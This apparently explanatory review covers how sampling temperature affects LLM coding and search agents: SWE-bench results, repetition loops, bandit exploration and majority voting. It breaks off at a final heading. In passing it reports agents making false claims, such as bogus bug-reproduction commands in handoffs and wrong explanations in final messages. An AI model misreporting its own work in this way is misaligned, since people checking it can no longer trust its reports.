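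### A test on 500 software issues

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on all 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further on software issues, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral.

Each model ran in two scaffolds. The researchers wrote the first, nano-agent, so no model could have seen it in training. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE was trained in it. For each pairing of model and scaffold, the researchers ran the whole benchmark ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0. Attempts averaged about 31 tool calls.

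The table gives the average share of issues solved. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 (T = 1) | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 (T = 1) | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 (T = 0.2) | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
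| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 (T = 0.2) | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 (T = 0.6) | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 (T = 0.6) | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

DeepSWE did far worse at temperature 0. It solved 55 fewer issues per run on nano-agent and 76 fewer on R2E-Gym, and both gaps are more than 20 times their standard errors. Qwen3-32B's score didn't change on nano-agent and fell by 1.6 points on R2E-Gym. That fall has a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons.

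Devstral-2 showed no difference, but this is weak evidence about temperature in general, because 0.2 is already close to greedy. In the settings-file example, where yaml has a probability of 0.60 at T = 1, sampling at T = 0.2 picks yaml almost 99% of the time. These runs don't show how Devstral-2 would do at a temperature of 1.

Devstral-2's score depended much more on the scaffold than on the temperature, differing by almost 29 points between nano-agent and R2E-Gym. Details of the setup can also change a score by more than most temperature changes do. Agentica's documentation page for its own model, *DeepSWE Preview*, reports an average success rate of 42.2% over 16 runs on R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues got 34.4% with the same scaffold, the recommended temperature and the same limit of 100 steps. The 8-point gap is too large to be explained by variation between runs, and its cause is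 unknown.

### Runs at temperature 0 still disagree

The standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the recommended temperature in all six rows of the table, though ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. At temperature 0, Devstral-2's chance of solving an R2E-Gym issue was 35.4% with one attempt and about 60% with five. These figures would be the same if greedy decoding had made the attempts identical.

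Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and found the first token that differed, counting from the end of the shared prompt. For DeepSWE on nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding therefore delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens, in runs that go on for dozens of tool calls. Rounding differences on the server could still change something important during the rest of the run.

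Many of these first differences probably change only the wording, but in one case the plan changed just after the wording did. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop over its pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They diverged at token 94, after which one run planned to search for the Paginator class and the other planned to check the Django source code.

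In the first run, the agent guessed the file's path and searched only there. The guess was right, but the agent then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the attempt failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, looked at the code more carefully, found the right place and solved the task.

The researchers treat the phrase at token 94 as the start of a cascade. The phrase plausibly led to the first search. Its effect on the final outcome is less certain, because the two runs also differed in many later tokens, and another run that began with the first phrase might have put the method in the right place.

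### How many runs a comparison needs

Single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and the worst of ten. A developer who tries two temperatures once each and sees a gain of 2 points has therefore learned very little. The number of runs needed at each setting is about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per setting, a 2-point difference takes about nine, and a 5-point difference takes two.

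Nine runs of 500 tasks add up to 4,500 attempts per setting. A smaller benchmark needs about as many attempts because its scores are noisier. With 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation of scores across runs would be about 4.7 points, and a developer would need almost 90 runs. Few comparisons of temperature on agents are nearly this large, so most could miss a 2-point effect in either direction.

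### Luck matters on some tasks more than others

Comparing pass@5 (the share of issues solved in at least one of five runs) with pass^5 (the share solved in all five) shows how consistently DeepSWE solves the same issues. With R2E-Gym at temperature 1, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. The table uses these figures to divide the issues into three groups, and compares the size of each group with what we would expect if every issue had the same chance of success.

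| | All five attempts succeed | Some succeed | None succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| If every issue had a 34.4% chance | 0.5% | 87.4% | 12.1% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| If every issue had a 63.5% chance | 10.3% | 89.0% | 0.6% |

If each attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of success, DeepSWE would solve about 0.5% of issues five times out of five. The real figure is about 30 times as high, so its successes are concentrated in certain issues. It failed all five attempts on almost half of the issues. Retrying those at the same temperature is unlikely to help much. The model may lack the knowledge to solve them or repeat the same mistake.

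Variation between runs supports the same conclusion. The score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points if each of the 500 issues had a 34.4% chance of success, and 0 if the agent solved the same issues in every run. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points.

Extra attempts can help with the middle group. *DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI, which helped develop the model, reports that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 71.0% of issues. Using generated tests and a trained verifier to pick one of the 16 raised the success rate to 59%, from 42.2% for a single attempt.

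The best temperature can differ between agents that get one attempt and agents that get many, since extra variety lowers each attempt's chance of success but raises the chance that at least one of many succeeds. On single questions, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that spreading attempts over several temperatures usually improves little on a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts.

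### Why does DeepSWE lose so much?

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration improves DeepSWE's problem-solving. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removed most or all of the advantage that extra training gave DeepSWE over its base model, Qwen3-32B. At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE beat Qwen3-32B by 15.0 points on nano-agent and 10.5 on R2E-Gym. At temperature 0, it led by only 4.0 points on nano-agent and trailed by 3.1 on R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which it was trained.

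Qwen3-32B faced the same tasks in the same scaffolds on the same kind of server, and greedy decoding cost it little or nothing. Something about the extra training is therefore the likeliest cause. (The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Qwen3-32B's other temperature was 0.6 instead of 1.)

The training used reinforcement learning. According to Together AI, each step of the final training run gave the model 64 issues and eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its fix passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. The algorithm compared the attempts on each issue and made the model more likely to produce the tokens in the better ones. If all eight attempts were identical, none would be better than the others, so the model must have sampled at a temperature above 0.

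This process improves the average result of sampled attempts without measuring how greedy decoding would do. Suppose the model can begin a task in three ways. It picks the first 40% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those attempts, and it picks each of the other two 30% of the time and succeeds in 40% of those attempts. Sampling succeeds 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4), while greedy decoding always picks the first and succeeds 20% of the time. Longer training should make the model less likely to begin the first way, but DeepSWE's developers stopped after 200 steps. They also adjusted the algorithm to encourage exploration, which may have left the model with more choices like this one, where the options have similar probabilities.

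DeepSWE may work best at a temperature of 1 because its developers trained it at that temperature. This hypothesis is plausible but untested. Agentica recommends 1, and rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, the documentation for the training software, sets 1 in its evaluation script. But neither Agentica's page nor Together AI's account gives the temperature used in training. Bjarnason and colleagues also tested nothing between 0 and 1, so DeepSWE might do just as well at 0.6.

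Results for other models trained with reinforcement learning are mixed. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that such models often did better on mathematics as the temperature rose. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that one such model performed fairly consistently across temperatures, while its base model got worse above a temperature of 1.

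The second study also shows why the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. Reinforcement learning had concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer tokens, so on one set of mathematics problems it needed a temperature of 0.9 to be about as random as its base model was at 0.6. DeepSWE may therefore be less random at a temperature of 1 than its base model would be.

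Another possible explanation is the endless repetition that greedy decoding causes in some models. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found this repetition in DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose accuracy differed by 12 to 18 points between greedy decoding and sampling at 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math, the difference was at most 1.7 points. DeepSWE's losses of 11 and 15 points are similar in size to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill differences. The two explanations are compatible, since training may have made DeepSWE prone to repetition.

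Running DeepSWE at several temperatures between 0 and 1 would show whether its score rises gradually with temperature or recovers as soon as there is any randomness. Training copies of Qwen3-32B at different temperatures, then testing each copy at all of those temperatures, would show whether the best temperature follows the one used in training.

### Other agents show smaller effects

DeepSWE is an extreme case among the agents researchers have tested. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 75.47% on 1,000 tool-use tasks at temperature 0 and 75.60% with sampling.

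*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) had models experiment with a hidden system to work out its rules. It compared temperatures 0 and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, on six kinds of task at two levels of difficulty. Some scores changed a lot. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 scored 27 points higher at temperature 0. But lower temperatures raised some scores and reduced others, and the average difference for each model was less than 2 points, so the large individual changes are probably noise.

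Roush and colleagues ran no agents below a temperature of 1, but two of their cut-off rules, top-nσ and P-less, come close to greedy decoding because they usually keep only one token. P-less drops every token less probable than the chance that two random draws would match. At a temperature of 1, across the five sets of runs in which they also tested plain sampling, agents solved 148 of 300 issues with top-nσ, 133 with P-less and 141 with no cut-off. Removing most of the randomness made no clear difference to how many issues these Qwen3.5 models solved.

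Studies that vary the temperature within the usual range sometimes find that a middle value works best. *Solvent* (2026) tested an agent that plans how to make a target molecule from chemicals in stock. On 500 targets, with one attempt each, the agent scored highest at a temperature of 0.8, beating its score at 1.0 by 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 9.8). This interval is too favorable to 0.8 because the researchers singled out that temperature after seeing that it had done best.

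The best temperature also differs between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two unnamed models at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten attempts per task. One did best between about 0.85 and 1.0, and the other at 0.55. The second model had top-p and top-k limits, which the researchers think made it less sensitive to temperature.

Some agents need randomness because they choose among several candidate actions. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), an agent that acts in a physical environment generates the candidates, and a second model compares them before the agent acts. At temperature 0 the candidates are nearly identical, so the second model has little to compare. The agent's score rose from 52.6% at temperature 0 to 60.0% at 1.25, then dropped sharply from 1.75 onward. This gain wouldn't carry over to an agent that generates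 one action and carries it out.

None of these comparisons shows a clear overall gain from lowering the temperature to 0. This is evidence against the idea that random slips cause a large share of agents' failures, at least for these models at ordinary temperatures. It isn't conclusive, because greedy decoding could prevent some slips but also remove some chances to recover, leaving the success rate about the same.

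### Solving the task and getting the facts right

Task success is only a proxy for factual accuracy. A coding agent can pass every test and still explain the bug incorrectly in its final message, since the tests check only the code. An agent that truthfully reports that it couldn't fix the bug counts as a failure. DeepSWE solved many more issues at temperature 1 than at 0, but nobody counted the false statements in its notes and reports at either setting.

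*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) presents RepoReason, a benchmark that tests accuracy more directly. The agent sees a test from a real Python library with one value blanked out and must work out the missing value. It can search and read the library's code but can't edit or run anything. In an easy example, a program adds two entries to an empty cache with room for two, and the blank is the number of entries the cache then holds. Harder questions require the agent to trace a calculation through many functions in different files.

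Li and colleagues obtained every answer by running the code, so each one is a definite fact. They also changed the inputs of the original tests so that models couldn't just repeat the published values. This change lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 73% to 61%.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 66.98% of the 2,492 questions correctly at temperature 0 and 67.98% at temperature 1. Chance could easily explain a 1-point gap on this many questions. The score at temperature 1 was higher for six of the seven libraries and equal for the seventh, so a small real gain is possible. The results rule out a large benefit from greedy decoding (temperature 0), because any advantage would be less than 2 points even with a cautious margin of error.

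At both temperatures, accuracy fell as answers depended on more separate pieces of information, and the correlation was almost the same at temperature 0 (−0.22) as at 1 (−0.23). In one typical failure, an agent that had to list paths through a network reconstructed the network correctly but ignored a limit on path length. Mistakes like this look more like gaps in reasoning than unlucky sampling, although only repeated attempts at the same question could confirm that.

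No comparable study seems to exist for complete web, customer-service or research agents, which is a serious gap because much of their work is stating facts. The nearest substitute is the benchmark in *First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers shopping, booking and ride-hailing. Each question includes a screenshot and a request that mixes firm requirements with preferences. Answering takes a single step, so errors can't build up as they do in an agent's run.

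Some requests are impossible. For example, a user needs a room that sleeps four and has one king-size bed, but no room on the screen meets both requirements. The correct response is to say so, and recommending a room anyway is close to fabrication. Ju and colleagues tested ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Seed model at six temperatures. The last row gives the share of answers that matched those the model gave at temperature 0.

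| | T = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 78.7% | 88.2% | 79.4% | 81.1% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Several acceptable options | 77.0% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Impossible request | 84.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% | 61.4% | 77.6% | 77.8% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.7% | 72.2% | 71.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| Same answer as at T = 0 | – | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 78.1% |

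Ju and colleagues consider this effect moderate and call the model's tendency to refuse stable. But accuracy on impossible requests was not stable, since it fell by 23 points between temperatures of 0 and 0.6 and then recovered by 16. At face value, temperature 0 was the best setting for avoiding invented solutions and the worst for finding the right option when there was one.

Temperature probably didn't cause this pattern. If it did, answers at 0.2 should match the greedy answers more often than answers at 1.0 do. Both matched equally often, and answers from the middle of the range matched least. Something else may have changed between the runs, such as the hosted model or the grading, since Ju and colleagues also used Doubao as the judge. A second run at temperature 0 would show how often answers vary at a fixed temperature.

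## Can too little randomness make an agent loop, stall or give up?

With at least some models, greedy decoding can make the model repeat text until it reaches a length limit, or make an agent keep searching until its budget runs out. Raising the temperature often fixes both problems, but it helps much less when an agent settles on the first decent option and never tries the others.

### How a loop keeps itself going

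Some passages in training text repeat many times, so a model learns that a sentence will probably appear again if it has just appeared several times. Each new copy makes the next one more likely.

Suppose a model has begun to repeat a 30-token sentence. At each step, it gives nearly all the probability to the next token of the sentence and the rest to one alternative that would end the loop. The table shows how many times, on average, the model would repeat the sentence before the loop ends.

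| Probability of continuing at each token | Sampling at T = 1 | Sampling at T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 7 | about 1,300 | never leaves |
| 99.99% | about 330 | over 3 million | never leaves |

Greedy decoding cannot escape a loop as long as repetition remains the most likely choice. Even sampling at T = 1 works well only early in the loop, before the model becomes nearly certain to repeat itself.

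Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, reproduced this buildup in a small model they trained to find paths through a network of points. When one training example in a thousand was a long loop, the probability that the model would go around again rose toward 1 as the model looped. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

Agents can repeat actions in a similar way. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose among ten buttons after a history in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose that button up to 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. An agent that has run one failing command five times has a similar history in its prompt. If the error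 message is the same each time, it gives the agent little reason to try a different command.

### Does a higher temperature cure the cause?

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word parts appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose.

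Greedy decoding alone can't explain the loops, because some models hardly looped at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned to copy QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop no more often. The researchers also had QwQ-32B greedily continue the smaller model's text from just before one loop, and it made substantial progress on the problem without getting stuck.

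Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause, and they demonstrate two ways it can produce loops. In the first, the next useful step is hard to learn and going back is easy. Suppose the training examples go back with probability p and otherwise take the one correct step forward, but the model can't tell that step from n − 1 wrong ones. The best it can do is spread the forward probability evenly, which gives

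probability of the correct step = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step has a probability of 0.14 and going back has a probability of 0.30, so greedy decoding always goes back even though the training examples move forward 70% of the time.

In a path-finding task, a model prone to looping solved almost no puzzles at temperature 0 and about 72% at temperature 1. It still needed 67 tokens on average at the higher temperature, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The added randomness let the model escape loops by chance but didn't improve its knowledge of which way to go.

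The second kind of loop occurs when several paths are equally worth trying, but small errors make the model assign higher probability to the same one or two each time it returns to the fork. Greedy decoding solved 44% of these puzzles, while sampling at every tested temperature above 0 solved about 99%. At temperature 1, the solutions were also as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature is therefore a good remedy when the model's probabilities are nearly right, but only a stopgap when they are badly wrong.

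Changing the training examples to slightly favor paths not yet visited removed the second kind of loop. The model then solved every puzzle with greedy decoding, which uses no randomness.

These puzzles are much simpler than real reasoning, where both problems can occur together. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake on a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. The models in the competition test were also small by current standards, but repetition at temperature 0 also occurred in larger models, such as GLM 4.7 in Roig's document tests.

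Loops can account for a large part of a model's apparent weakness. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) also found that greedy decoding lowered a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model's mathematics score by about 12 points compared with a temperature of 0.6, and it attributes the gap to loops and responses that hit the length limit. Further training raised the same model's score by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Much of that improvement came from finishing more often, since the trained model was within 1.5 points of the original when the researchers forced an answer from unfinished responses.

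### A search agent that would not commit

*Scrouting* (Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an agent stalling. It describes a system for fixing software bugs in which a model with 7 billion parameters searches the code and writes a short handoff listing the files that probably need changing. A larger model then uses the handoff to write the fix.

The researchers ran the search model on 450 issues kept out of its training, once with greedy decoding and once at a temperature of 0.9. Recall here is the share of files needing changes that the handoff listed, and precision is the share of listed files that needed changes.

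| | Greedy | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a handoff | 21.3% | 71.8% |
| Recall per handoff | 51.7% | 42.6% |
| Precision per handoff | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Recall over all runs | 11.0% | 30.6% |

The last row is the product of the first two:

Greedy: 0.213 × 0.517 = 0.110

T = 0.9: 0.718 × 0.426 = 0.306

Sampling produced 3.4 times as many handoffs as greedy decoding, but recall per handoff fell to 0.82 times the greedy level. The overall gain was about 2.8 times, all of it from committing to an answer more often. The greedy version lost 24 runs to timeouts, and excluding those issues reduces the gain to 2.65 times.

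Sampling also produced more false claims. The 96 greedy handoffs listed about two files each, which at 72.6% precision means roughly 55 wrong files in total. The 323 sampled handoffs contained roughly 220. The number of correct files also rose, from about 140 to 400, but proportionally less than the number of wrong ones. Greedy decoding would therefore have scored better on a test that counted only errors.

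Recall per handoff may have dropped because greedy runs committed only on the easier issues, rather than because randomness made the search worse. If the sampled runs did equally well on the 96 issues where greedy runs committed, an average recall of 39% on the other 227 would explain the entire drop. In a separate check on 100 issues, commitment tripled while recall per handoff stayed almost the same.

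Mukunda NS and colleagues say that greedy decoding made the model less likely to declare a result, but they don't establish why. The model may have given another search a higher probability than stopping at every turn. Suppose that on each of 30 turns it gives a 4% probability to writing its handoff and 96% to another search. Greedy decoding would never write the handoff, while sampling at T = 1 would write it in 71% of runs. This effect would be strongest in models that have learned to finish but give finishing too low a probability at each step, so the result may not carry over to other agents.

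### Random wording is not exploration

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) defines exploration as deliberately gathering information to evaluate alternatives and reduce uncertainty. A coding agent explores when it runs a test that would distinguish between two explanations of a bug. If it happens to sample a different search command, it may learn something, but random sampling does not direct it toward the most informative command.

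Researchers study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the button it pressed. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a score and presses the highest. One common version is

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. After 100 rounds, a button with 50 presses and an average payoff of 0.50 scores 0.93. A button that paid off once in four presses scores 1.77. UCB tries that button again, since four presses are too few to rule it out.

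The temperature formula has no term like n to count how many times the model has tried an option. Raising the temperature flattens the model's existing preferences in the same way whether it has tried an option 50 times or never.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-4 five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In five of ten runs with a basic prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. At temperature 1, this happened in four of ten runs, and a difference of one run is no evidence that temperature had an effect.

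The researchers also had GPT-4 state a probability for each button, then drew the choice at random from those probabilities. GPT-4 no longer abandoned the best button, but it kept pressing all five about equally often and made little use of what it had learned. The only setup that worked well used temperature 0 and a prompt containing a hint about the need to explore, the average payoff of each button and an instruction to reason step by step.

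These results are from an old model, but Gemma 2 showed the same tendency in tests a year later. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 65% of the buttons, and it had nearly stopped trying new ones after about ten rounds. With 20 buttons, it tried 45%.

The model could usually work out which button to choose, but it often chose another. When Schmied and colleagues asked it to calculate the UCB scores before choosing, it identified the right button 87% of the time. Even after correct calculations, it chose the best button it had already tried more often (58%) than the one with the highest score (21%). Making the model try every button once at the start helped most and brought it close to UCB's performance.

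### Why more temperature adds little

Raising the temperature enough to make an agent try a neglected option also makes the rest of its output less reliable. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to an untried tool and 99.9% to its usual one. At T = 1.5, the untried tool's probability rises to only about 1%, while the file names and numbers in the agent's commands become more prone to error.

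Many useful experiments also take several steps. If testing an idea takes five unusual actions in a row, and the agent samples each with a probability of 20%, it completes the test about once in 3,100 attempts. Writing down a plan to test the idea can make all five steps likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that temperature sampling doesn't systematically encourage deep exploration.

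Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a game in which the model repeatedly chose between two planets, X and Y. When both planets paid equally, each model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of its runs at temperature 0. This repetition didn't reduce the models' earnings, because neither planet was better. When X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%, Gemini earned 74 coins in 100 rounds at temperature 0 and 50 at temperature 2.

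At the higher temperature, Gemini switched planets after 51% of its losses but also after 32% of its wins. Much of the switching after wins was noise, because a player seeking information has little reason to leave a planet where it keeps winning. The game is a weak test of whether sticking with one choice does harm, because the better planet was always X, which the models nearly always chose first. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason about what to try.

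Too little randomness can make results more extreme. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the model Centaur became much more repetitive at temperature 0, and its runs split into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Most of the study's other findings were similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

### Newer agents need better options

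In the most informative recent test, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), models worked in a simulated laboratory with 160,000 possible protein variants and could take up to 60 noisy measurements. With each measurement, a model could test a new variant or retest an earlier one, and at the end it picked one variant as the best.

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on repeats. A simple scripted strategy used 24% and found a better variant. Setting the temperature to 1.0 reduced the share of repeats by 0.3 percentage points for Opus, 1.0 for DeepSeek and 5.5 for Gemini, whose share was still about 90%. The quality of the final choices barely changed.

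Giving the models a list of ten untried variants helped much more. Most of the new variants the models proposed were unusable, and they repeated earlier ones when they ran short of new ones. On data from a real protein, without the list, DeepSeek tested an average of only 2.4 different variants per campaign and Gemini tested 3.9. With the list, the value of their final choices rose by more than 3 points on a scale with a maximum of 8.8.

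Trying more variants did not always lead to better choices. Only 14% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's measurements were repeats, but it still chose worse variants than the script, often because it relied on one lucky reading. When Karim and Keon turned on reasoning for two of the models that repeated too much, those models tried more variants but made worse final choices.

Work on coding agents gives a similar result for temperature. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers left a file containing the solution in the agent's working environment. The model gpt-oss-120b used the file in 37% of runs. Changing the temperature had a negligible effect, whereas prompting the model to reflect on what it had found raised the figure to 53%. The agent may sometimes have ignored the file because using it looked like cheating.

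### When variety helps and when it hurts

Extra variety is most useful when retries use few resources and a reliable check can recognize a success. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks at a low temperature but repeats the same attempt every time. At a higher temperature, each attempt has a 35% chance of success on every task, independent of the others. With one attempt, the low temperature is better. With five attempts and a perfect check, the low temperature still solves 40% of tasks, while the higher one solves about 88%. Real agents fall between repeating the same attempt and making fully independent ones.

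The check has to be good. In a later test of the bug-fixing system, 249 handoffs claimed to include a command that reproduced the bug. The system ran each command before passing on the claim, and found that 50 claims were genuine and 174 were false. If the check had missed a tenth of the false claims, about 17 would have gone through with the 50 genuine ones, and a quarter of the surviving claims would have been false. (All these handoffs came from sampling at 0.9, so the high rate of false claims may not be due to the temperature.)

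A research agent that samples three different revenue figures has no such check. It can compare them, for example by voting, but it can't run any of them to see which is true.

Retries don't help at all when an action is irreversible, such as a payment, because further attempts can't undo a mistake. The greater willingness to commit that helped the search agent is a liability here, because a wrong payment loses money, while stalling wastes time.

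## When does voting over several samples reduce errors?

A developer can sample several answers and keep the most common one. This reduces errors when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Voting increases errors when the model gives a wrong answer most often, and has no effect when every sample contains the same mistake.

### The original method

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, which they named self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled 40 responses to each question, mostly at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

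Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to end in the same answer, while faulty ones tend to end in different answers. One question asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. In one sampled response, it subtracted both distances and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

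The table shows accuracy for PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time.

| Test | Greedy | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| HotpotQA (factual questions, answered from memory) | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Voting helped most in mathematics and less on factual questions. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit. Newer models get nearly all GSM8K questions right on the first try, so voting can't improve their scores by anything close to the earlier 18 points.

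Voting compares only the final answers. When a model was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the largest Albany in the United States, the sampled responses correctly answered "no" but gave slightly wrong population figures. An agent that saves the winning response in its notes also saves those figures.

### Why the samples have to differ

Voting needs a temperature above 0, because greedy decoding would produce nearly the same response every time. A single sampled response may be less accurate than the greedy one, but a vote over several can be more accurate than either. With the smaller model UL2-20B, accuracy on AQuA was 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sample and 25.3% with a vote over ten. When Wang and colleagues generated the ten responses with beam search, which produces more similar texts, the vote's accuracy was only 21.2%.

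Voting also avoids greedy decoding's reliance on a single line of reasoning, because the share of samples that reach an answer estimates the model's total probability of reaching it by any line of reasoning.

### The mathematics of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of samples n, the majority is correct with probability

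P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n

For five samples and p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68.

| Accuracy of one sample | Vote over 5 | Vote over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer is more common. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, voting leaves its average accuracy at 50%, as lowering the temperature did in the earlier two-question example.

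When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, the correct answer will almost always win a vote over 40 samples.

### Errors that all the samples share

Average accuracy alone doesn't predict whether voting will help. The three models in this table all average 60% accuracy on questions with two possible answers.

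| Chance of a correct answer | One sample | Vote over 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% |
| 90% on half of the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 58% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

In the second and third rows, the samples' errors are correlated because some questions lead to wrong answers in most or all of the samples. Tan and colleagues found that such errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger, which suggests that voting with a single model may become less useful.

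Samples can share errors that come from a retrieved source as well as from the model. If an agent has opened an outdated web page, all five samples may correctly copy the same outdated revenue figure. Voting would help only if each sample had run its own search and most had found a better page.

### Where in a task should the vote take place?

An agent can vote on its final answer, on each step or on its plan. Voting on the final answer is the simplest, but it requires several complete runs. Each run carries out its own actions, so five runs of a booking agent could make five bookings. Voting on each step avoids this because the scaffold carries out only the winning action.

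Step-level voting also stops errors before later steps build on them. With a 1% error rate per step, a single run has a 0.99^1000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, or about 0.004%. A vote over complete runs can't help much, because almost every run contains an error. With an independent five-way vote at each step, an error gets through only if at least three samples are wrong:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

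The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is then about 99%.

This result depends heavily on the samples being independent. Suppose one error in ten is a fixed mistake that every sample makes, so voting always fails on one step in 1,000. The chance of completing the task then drops from 99% to about 37%, and more samples would hardly raise it.

### A million steps without an error

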